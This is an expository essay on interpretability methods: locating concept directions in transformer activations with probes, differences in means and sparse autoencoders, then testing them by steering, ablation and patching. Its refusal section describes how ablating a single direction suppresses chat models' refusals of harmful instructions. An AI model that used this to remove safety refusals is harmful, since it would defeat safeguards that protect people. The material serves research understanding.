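# Finding Features First and Testing Their Causal Role Second in Neural Network Interpretability

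## Directions in a network's activations and the two-step method

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Training produces these intermediate steps by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. Many look for concepts inside the network, such as whether a statement is true, what language a sentence is in or whether a request is harmful. They usually work in two steps. First they find a pattern in the network's internal numbers that tracks the concept. Then they alter that pattern while the network runs and see whether the network's behaviour changes. It is an open question whether separating the two steps this way is sound or limits what researchers can learn.

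Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. Call it h. Each layer adds something to h instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out a rescaling operation) as

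next h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

where the attention block, Attn, brings in information from other token positions and the multilayer perceptron, MLP, transforms each position on its own. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it remains available to every later layer, unless some layer in between cancels it.

A direction is a vector v in the same space as the activations. Only where it points matters, so it can be scaled to length one. The projection of an activation vector h onto v is the dot product v·h, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Even with thousands of entries, the projection is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along v.

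Interpretability researchers look for concepts in directions rather than in individual entries of the activation vector. Early work examined single neurons, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, the architecture also doesn't single out individual entries, so one could rotate the coordinate system and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes. A concept may therefore lie along any direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks even encode more concepts than they have dimensions, by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

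Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues formulate it as two claims. The projection of an activation onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation influences behaviour accordingly. The definition of a dot product does not guarantee that the same direction will do both. The weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, has considerable experimental support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies showing that the strong version, which covers all concepts, is false for some models.

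### Finding a candidate direction

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts from an activation h whether a concept is present. It computes w·h + b. Training adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b on labelled examples until the result separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Researchers then often take w as the candidate direction, meaning the direction they propose the network uses to represent the concept, before testing it causally.

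The difference in means needs no training. It is the average activation over inputs that have the concept minus the average over inputs that lack it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that if the inputs come in matched pairs, this equals the average of the differences within the pairs. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two averages, so it suggests how large a later intervention should be, which a probe's weights do not.

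Both methods presuppose a concept that someone has chosen and labelled beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For each activation h it computes a list of coefficients z, almost all of them zero, and uses them to form a weighted sum of dictionary directions, the reconstruction ĥ. In its standard form, training minimises

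‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The dictionary typically holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has entries (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The directions are unlabelled, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs on which a coefficient is largest and guess what they have in common.

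None of these calculations uses the network's output. A probe and a difference in means need activations and labels, and an SAE needs only activations. As long as the labels describe the inputs and not the network's responses, deleting every layer after the one under study would not change the candidate directions.

### Intervening on a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the network runs, so that h becomes h + αv. The researcher chooses α. Its size sets the strength of the intervention, and its sign determines whether the intervention pushes towards the concept or away from it. In the example above, α = 2 turns (3, 1) into (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6.

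Ablation removes the component of the activation that lies along the direction. For a unit vector v, h becomes h − (v·h)v. In the example this gives (1.44, −1.08), which has zero projection onto v, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. Elsewhere in the literature, ablation can also mean switching off a whole component, such as an attention head. Steering shows whether more of the direction is enough to cause a behaviour, while ablation shows whether the behaviour survives without it.

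An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, takes its replacement value from a second run of the network. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of storing an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserting it at the same place in a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment can't detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. Replacing the entire activation is whole-state patching, and it involves no learned direction. To exchange only the component along a unit vector v, one replaces the activation h with h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where h′ is the activation from the other run. This gives the projection onto v the value it had in the other run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

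### The two steps applied to refusal

Companies train chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what produces these refusals inside 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their study is a convenient example of the two-step method, partly because it departs from the method at one point.

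Arditi and colleagues began by gathering harmful instructions from four existing collections and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. They used 128 of each to compute directions and another 32 of each for validation. They ran each model on the prompts and recorded its activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At every layer and each of these token positions, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions would yield 160 candidates.

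In the plain form of the method, the next step is a detection check. One projects the activations of held-out prompts onto a candidate direction and measures how well the projections separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A common score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a larger projection than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even a perfect score would not show whether the direction produces refusal. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal coincide in these data. A direction that only represents a dangerous topic would therefore pass the check as easily as one that produces refusal.

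The second step is meant to tell these apart. Arditi and colleagues added the vector to the activations at the layer it came from, at all token positions, while the model processed 100 harmless instructions. Separately, they ablated the direction at every layer and position while the model processed 100 harmful instructions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because a reply can avoid those phrases and still be incoherent or innocuous, they also had another model, Llama Guard 2, classify each reply as safe or unsafe. As predicted, adding the vector increased refusal and ablating the direction reduced it.

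The researchers departed from the two-step method in how they chose the final vector. They used the difference in means to generate candidates, then tested each one on the validation prompts instead of ranking them by detection. They kept the vector that best suppressed refusal under ablation and induced it under addition, with little other change in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the contrast between locating a representation and testing it, but in the original study the researchers did some of the testing before they settled on a direction. Success with one direction also does not show that it is the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

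### How the field describes its own method

Researchers themselves present their work as following this two-step method. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from a range of laboratories and universities, divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposition, description and validation. Researchers first break the network into simpler parts, such as the dictionary directions of an SAE. They then propose what each part does and test whether the proposal is correct. If it fails, they go back to improve the description or the decomposition. The first two steps yield a candidate and a hypothesis about it. The third corresponds to the causal test, although Sharkey and colleagues also allow other tests, such as predicting unusual failures.

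Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which "identifies the roles of network components", from concept-based interpretability, which "identifies network components for given roles". SAEs belong to the first approach and probes to the second. Both approaches need a separate causal test. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, then confirming those hypotheses with causal interventions or other methods. They also complain that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

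*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains how the two-step method arose. Probing alone could show only what can be predicted from an activation, so researchers added interventions on the representations that probes had detected, and later intervened on SAE directions in the same way. More recent work assumes this method. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), a study of reasoning in languages with little training data, describes its selection of features as observational and makes causal claims only after modifying activations. It counts a set of features as sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in the weaker language, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in the stronger one, and specific if matched random features do not have the same effect.

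The boundary between the two steps is less clear in practice than in these descriptions. Zhang and colleagues split the field into localising and steering, but their localising methods include patching and ablation, which are already interventions. Wehner and colleagues likewise describe identification followed by control, but one of the identification methods they list does not rely on detection. It scores the network's outputs and optimises a change to the activations until the scores improve. This method uses the same objective to find a direction and to measure its effect.

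On one view, the separation is a strength because the first step doesn't use the network's output, so a change in behaviour at the second step is independent evidence that the direction has a causal role. On another view, the first step selects for the wrong property. A direction can track a concept closely but have little influence on what the network does. The second step then tests poor candidates, and a failure is only weak evidence that no better one exists. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that among ten SAE features that respond to particular names, the more selective ones tended to have weaker causal effects (a correlation of −0.56). *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction that detects the concept well pushes behaviour the opposite way. Those who hold the second view would choose directions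 by their causal effect from the start, as distributed alignment search does.

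## Information a network encodes and information it uses

Detection and causal effect can come apart because networks carry information that they do not use. A network encodes a concept at some layer if a decoder, such as a linear probe, can recover the concept from that layer's activations on inputs outside the decoder's training data. The network uses the information if its later computation depends on it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this kind of dependence precise. If a function F computes X from Y and some other variables, X depends on Y when there is at least one setting z of the other variables and one pair of values y and y′ for which

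F(z, y) ≠ F(z, y′)

In words, changing Y alone sometimes changes X.

A network can encode information without using it. Suppose a toy network rates film reviews from two numbers, a sentiment score s and a length ℓ, which is 1 for long reviews and 0 for short ones. The hidden layer copies both, so h = (s, ℓ), and the output is 3·h₁ + 0·h₂. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers ℓ exactly for every review. But steering along (0, 1) with any strength α leaves the output at 3s + 0·(ℓ + α) = 3s, and ablating the direction doesn't change the output either.

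Changing the 0 in the output formula to a 5 makes the output depend heavily on length but leaves the activations, and therefore every probing result, unchanged. No analysis of activations and labels alone could tell the two networks apart, because they differ only in a weight that comes after the layer. Real transformers could easily contain unused information like this, because information persists in the residual stream and a concept may remain decodable long after the last computation that used it.

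### How probing research arrived at the distinction

Researchers who trained probes on language models in the late 2010s often took high accuracy as evidence that a model had learned the property. In an early check on this practice, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. To measure this, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can only do well on this control task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

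On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

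Other researchers accepted the need for a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one tag in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own prompting method scored 74.48% on them and would have ranked as the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

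Control labels remain in use, often adapted to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

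A selective probe is better evidence that the network encodes a property, but selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode a property that is useless for their task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They selected examples in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained sentence encoders on these examples and, for comparison, on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then probed both for tense. For one recurrent encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8% after training on the past-tense data and 82.9% after training on the ordinary sample, compared with 50% for guessing.

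Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. They also built an artificial task similar to the film-review example, in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although c was irrelevant to the answer, a probe could detect its presence well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden layers, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain more irrelevant information.

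A property that is useless for a task can still affect a network's output, because networks also learn behaviors that don't help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not intervene on the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did so in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final activations, then used a projection to remove the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

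| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
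| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, so BERT evidently uses that information. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did not reduce accuracy. The drop after removing syntactic dependencies is much weaker evidence of use than its size suggests, because eliminating them required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87), though six properties are too few to reveal anything but a very strong correlation.

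These figures describe only the final layer. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely retained them in the last. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and intervened on earlier layers, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle of the network. With the words hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers, so a researcher who chose the layer with the best probe would have missed layer 3.

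### Whether detection and intervention establish representation

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more than information and use before saying that a system represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts three of their criteria to language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an individual activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

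The test for information is a probe that succeeds on unseen inputs. The justification comes from information theory. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for a classifier that outputs probabilities, can't be lower than H(Z | h). A low loss therefore guarantees a minimum of information. If a property has two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

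Harding's test for use requires an ablation that makes every plausible decoder less certain about the property but leaves decoders for other properties unaffected. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation removes information about grammatical number, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the ablation has changed something other than how the model handles number.

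The procedure that Elazar and colleagues used only approximates this ideal. Harding notes that it removes only what linear probes can find and that nothing prevents it from disturbing other properties. Davies and Khakzar describe a trade-off between these faults, since a more powerful intervention removes more of the target property but may also disturb other properties more.

Testing for misrepresentation requires an experiment that the two-step method does not normally include. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that the proposed explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would shift the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged, and see whether BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical. The experiment has to use inputs on which the model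 fails, and a successful intervention improves the output. In the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues, the equivalent would be to take harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses and check whether the model represents them as harmful.

The usual two steps thus test whether a network encodes information and, if the ablation is clean enough, whether it uses that information, but they don't test for misrepresentation. Sources disagree about whether this is a gap. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close equivalents of Harding's other two criteria but drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* does see a gap, and argues that measures of how two things vary together, such as mutual information, cannot account for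 a state being wrong about something. Neither side thinks that decoding alone is enough.

### The argument for finding candidates first

Decoding can't establish that a network uses information, but researchers start with it mainly because it takes little compute. They can run the network over a dataset once, store the activations and train any number of probes on them. The search can also be broad, since an SAE produces thousands of candidate directions at a time, including some for concepts that nobody thought to label.

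Interventions take more computation because each one changes the activations, so at least the later layers have to run again. In the example with 160 candidate refusal directions, testing each one on the 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts takes 10,240 runs. Davies and Khakzar mention SAEs with up to 34 million features, and testing that many on the same number of prompts would take about 2.2 billion runs. Harding considers it infeasible to intervene on every activation when several properties are involved, and suggests using probes to decide where to look.

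Detection is supposed to make the problem manageable by reducing the number of candidate directions. A direction that doesn't vary with a concept is unlikely to be how the network represents that concept, so discarding the direction loses little. Intervention then eliminates candidates that track the concept but don't affect the output, such as the length direction in the film-review network. Any remaining direction carries information about the concept and affects the output.

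Causal testing takes less computation than these numbers suggest, because researchers don't have to test directions one at a time. A single backward pass gives the gradient of an output score with respect to an activation, and the dot product of that gradient with any direction estimates the effect of a small step along that direction. Methods that optimise a direction for its causal effect use such gradients to search without enumerating the alternatives. However, these methods need a particular behaviour to optimise for, whereas researchers can use the same stored activations to study many questions.

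The argument also holds only if the candidates found by detection include the direction the network actually uses. Intervention can reject candidates but not add them, so even a perfect causal test will not find that direction if detection missed it.

Elazar and colleagues come close to defending this premise when they write that a model can't use information that a probe fails to recover. This is correct for an ideal decoder, because a property that no decoder could recover from the activations would be statistically independent of them, and later layers could not obtain it from them. But a linear probe can miss information that later layers can use. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 and −1 equally often, and a concept is present when they have the same sign. A linear probe does no better than chance on it, but a later layer with a nonlinearity can compute it easily.

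Even an ideal decoder would show only that the concept is present somewhere in the activations. The causal test needs a specific direction, and a probe may recover the concept along a different direction from the one that influences later layers. Wehner and colleagues list further assumptions built into the methods for finding directions, including that a concept has a single representation, sits in one layer and stays the same across contexts. They warn that if an assumption is false, both identification and control will suffer. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong concept. Davies and Khakzar point out that early probing studies looked for the categories of traditional linguistics, though there was no particular reason to expect these to be the features that matter most in a language model.

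A defender of the two-step method can reply that science proceeds by trial and error, and that when a candidate fails, researchers can look for a better one, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend. But researchers can't tell from a failed intervention what went wrong. The network may not use the concept at that layer, or it may use it along a direction that was never among the candidates.

### A five-stage version of the method

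In the recent paper *From Correlation to Cause*, independent researcher Caleb Munigety argues for separating detection from causal testing. The method has five stages, in which researchers write down their hypotheses and criteria in advance, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, check whether the results hold under changed conditions, and assess how the features would perform in a deployed system. The central rule is that "a feature that correlates with a concept is a candidate" and becomes a finding only when intervening on it shifts behaviour in the predicted direction.

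Munigety applied all five stages to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The correct continuation is the name that has appeared only once, here Mary. Munigety measured performance as the difference between the model's logits, or raw scores, for the correct name and the other name. The difference averaged 3.73, and the correct name scored higher every time.

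Munigety used patching to find where in the network to look before extracting features, although extraction comes before causal testing in the list of stages. Patching one attention head in layer 9 was enough to restore the full difference between a run with one pair of names and a run with another. Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on that layer's activations at the final token. For each of the 16 names in the training sentences, at least one feature responded strongly when the name was the correct answer and weakly when it was the repeated one. Detection therefore worked well in this case, but Munigety had used interventions to choose the location.

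The causal tests gave a more modest result. Ablating one name's feature reduced the logit difference, as predicted, by an average of 0.67 on sentences where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on others. But ablating 15 such features at once lowered the average difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. The 15 features accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, and expects this to be typical of language models.

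The negative correlation between selectivity and causal effect comes from the same experiment. It is tentative, because it is based on only ten features and has a p-value of about 0.09. All ten were also among the most selective, so the result gives little evidence about how they compare with ordinary features.

The robustness tests show more about what detection and intervention each contribute. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded to their names almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for the name Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The features also detected their names with an AUC of 1.00 on the reworded sentences, although that test was easy because the negative examples did not contain the name.

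Munigety also tried eight names that had not appeared in the SAE's training sentences. GPT-2 still solved every case, but none of the ten features selected earlier was the most active for any of the new names. Instead, the most active feature was always one of three others, including one that was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The SAE had already learned these more general features, but they were not among the candidates because the selection favoured features that singled out one of the original 16 names.

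## Why the direction that detects best may not change the output

A linear probe can detect a concept as accurately as any linear classifier could, yet steering along its direction may barely change the output, even in a network that uses the concept. The best direction for detection depends on how activations vary from input to input, but what the later layers compute from those activations determines how much steering changes the output.

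### Detection, steering and the gradient

Suppose activations average μ₁ over inputs that have the concept and μ₀ over inputs that lack it, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference in means. Suppose also that activations scatter around both averages in the same way, with covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how much pairs of coordinates vary together.

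A detector computes w·h. Its average outputs for the two classes lie w·δ apart, and within each class its output has variance wᵀΣw. A good detector makes the gap large compared with the scatter. The weights that maximise (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣw) are

w = Σ⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

or any positive multiple of this. Statisticians call the method linear discriminant analysis. Most researchers train probes by logistic regression instead, but Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if the scatter is Gaussian and the data are unlimited.

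The detector and the difference in means point the same way if the scatter is equal in all directions, a condition that *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) states. Transformer activations don't meet this condition. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) recount in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that earlier studies found a few dimensions with disproportionately large variance.

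Steering brings in another quantity. Let f be an output score, such as the logit for a particular word, as a function of the activation. For a small step of size α along a unit vector v,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α g·v

where g is the gradient, the vector of rates at which the score changes with each coordinate of h. The gradient comes from the later layers and appears in neither δ nor Σ⁻¹δ. It can also differ from one input to the next unless the later computation is linear.

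If the later computation is linear, g·δ equals the difference between the two classes' average scores, and adding δ to an activation changes the score by exactly that amount. The concept may not cause this difference, because δ also includes anything else that accompanies the concept in the data. Still, g·δ describes a difference that occurs when the network runs normally. The corresponding product for the detector, g·Σ⁻¹δ, has no such interpretation.

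### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. A concept c is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest. An unrelated quantity n, such as the formality of the text, also varies between inputs, with variance 1. The layer computes

h₁ = c + n + e₁

h₂ = n + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with variance 0.1, and n and both noise terms are Gaussian. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Because the two coordinates share n, the covariance matrix is Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]].

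On its own, h₂ carries no information about c. But it reveals roughly how large n is, so a detector can use it to cancel n out of h₁. The formula gives weights proportional to (1.1, −1), and

1.1h₁ − h₂ = 1.1c + 0.1n + 1.1e₁ − e₂

The detector removes almost all of n and classifies about 98.9% of inputs correctly. The difference in means points along (1, 0). As a detector, it uses only h₁, which still contains n, so its accuracy is only about 83%.

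For steering, scale both directions to length one. The detector becomes (0.74, −0.67), and the difference in means is (1, 0). The effect of a unit step then depends on what the later layers compute:

| Score computed by later layers | Change from a unit step along the detector | Change from a unit step along the difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 0.07 | 1 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 1.41 | 1 |
| h₁ + 2h₂ | −0.61 | 1 |
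| h₂ | −0.67 | 0 |

Changing c from −1 to +1 raises each of the first three scores by 2, so they all depend equally on the concept. Yet steering along the detector has almost no effect on h₁ + h₂, a large effect on h₁ − h₂, and the opposite of the expected effect on h₁ + 2h₂. The score in the last row doesn't depend on the concept, but steering along the detector still changes it because the step also moves h₂. A researcher who steered only along the detector could therefore miss a concept that the network uses, or conclude that it uses one that it doesn't.

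The detector has the larger effect on h₁ − h₂ because that score also cancels n, and its gradient, (1, −1), is nearly parallel to the detector. More generally, a probe's weights make an effective steering direction if the later layers compute something close to the best detector. Training could well produce such layers when the task depends only on c and n interferes with reading it, but is less likely to when the task also depends on n. So neither method finds the direction with the larger effect in every network.

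### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. The simplest case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving both channels equally large weights. Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

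They distinguish a filter, the weights w that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, a vector a that describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter belongs to the equation ŝ = w·x, which estimates the signal from the data x. A pattern belongs to x = as + ε, which describes the data as a signal plus noise. For a single signal, one can convert a filter into a pattern with

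a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, both classes together. In the two-coordinate example, Σₓ is [[2.1, 1], [1, 1.1]], and multiplying it by the detector (1.1, −1) gives (1.31, 0). This is the direction of the difference in means, and the misleading weight on the second coordinate has disappeared.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known signal pattern. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Converting the weights to patterns gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The patterns were also more stable, because the weights changed whenever the noise did. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in language models. When they dropped a fifth of the data, differences in means changed less on average than probe directions, although their probes were more accurate.

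Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to image classifiers and showed that for a concept with two values, the pattern is the difference in means. In one experiment, they stamped dates onto images of skin lesions and trained a network on them. Patterns aligned better than filters with the true direction of the timestamp in every convolutional layer, while filters separated the classes better. However, they took the true direction from pairs of images with and without the timestamp, so the difference in means was likely to match it well. The result does not show which direction has more influence on the output.

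A pattern also has limits. The conversion assumes that signals add linearly and that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern of one will include channels that belong to the other. Most importantly, a pattern shows where a signal appears, not what depends on it. A region can reflect a mental process without contributing to it, so a pattern would not fully answer the surgeon's question either. Haufe and colleagues had only recordings, so they could not intervene to test whether a region contributes.

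### Why penalising a probe changes its direction

Many researchers train probes with a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the training loss to discourage large weights. Haufe and colleagues argue that such penalties don't make filters interpretable, because a constraint on the filter does not impose the same constraint on the pattern. But in their simulation, penalised filters resembled the true pattern more closely than unpenalised ones did, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.76 for two kinds of penalty.

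A formula from Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explains why a ridge penalty has this effect. They consider a linear regression probe trained on n examples and describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which activations vary without correlation. The probe's weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

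Without a penalty, the probe weights each component by its covariance with the concept divided by its variance, so it can put a large weight on a component that hardly varies. With a very large penalty, the variances stop mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a concept with two values, the probe then points along the difference between the two classes' mean activations. In the two-coordinate example, setting λ/n to 1 changes the probe's direction from (1.1, −1) to (2.1, −1). Its accuracy drops from 98.9% to about 94.4%, but a unit step along its direction now changes h₁ + h₂ by 0.47 instead of 0.07.

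Directions along which activations vary little are a particular problem in large activation spaces. In a sample of finite size n, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. Emneby and colleagues show that the resulting weight has a typical size of σ_f/(σ_v√n), where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target and σ_v is that of the activations along the direction. The weight grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

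A probe can put large weights on directions that barely vary even when chance plays no part. Emneby and colleagues also trained an unpenalised probe on a small transformer whose inputs they could enumerate completely, so there was no sampling error. The probe recovered its target almost perfectly, but 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, and steering with it had almost no effect. On held-out data, an unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the error of the penalised probe that steered best, but steering with it was still ineffective. Checking a probe on new data, the usual safeguard against overfitting, therefore can't reliably detect this problem.

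The theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers. It also shows only that unpenalised probes are prone to this failure. A penalised probe may still miss the direction that the network uses, especially if activations vary little along that direction.

### Measurement and intervention in the final layer

The effect of a unit step along a detector depends partly on the scale at which a network stores each activation. If the two-coordinate network were rebuilt so that h₂ was ten times larger and the later layers divided it by ten, every output would stay the same, but the detector would become (1.1, −0.1). A unit step along it would then change the first score in the table by 0.99 instead of 0.07. A unit step along the difference in means would still change that score by 1.

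If an invertible matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, it turns δ into Aδ, the detector w into (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the gradient g into (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The product g·δ stays the same, but g·w usually changes unless A is a rotation. Normalisation inside a transformer restricts which changes of coordinates later layers can undo exactly, but the final layer has no such restriction.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) applies this to the final layer. A language model computes a vector λ for the context and gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where γ(y) is a vector for that word. Any invertible linear change to the word vectors leaves all the probabilities the same if the context vectors are changed to match. Training therefore does not determine angles or lengths in either space. *The Linear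 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more broadly that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

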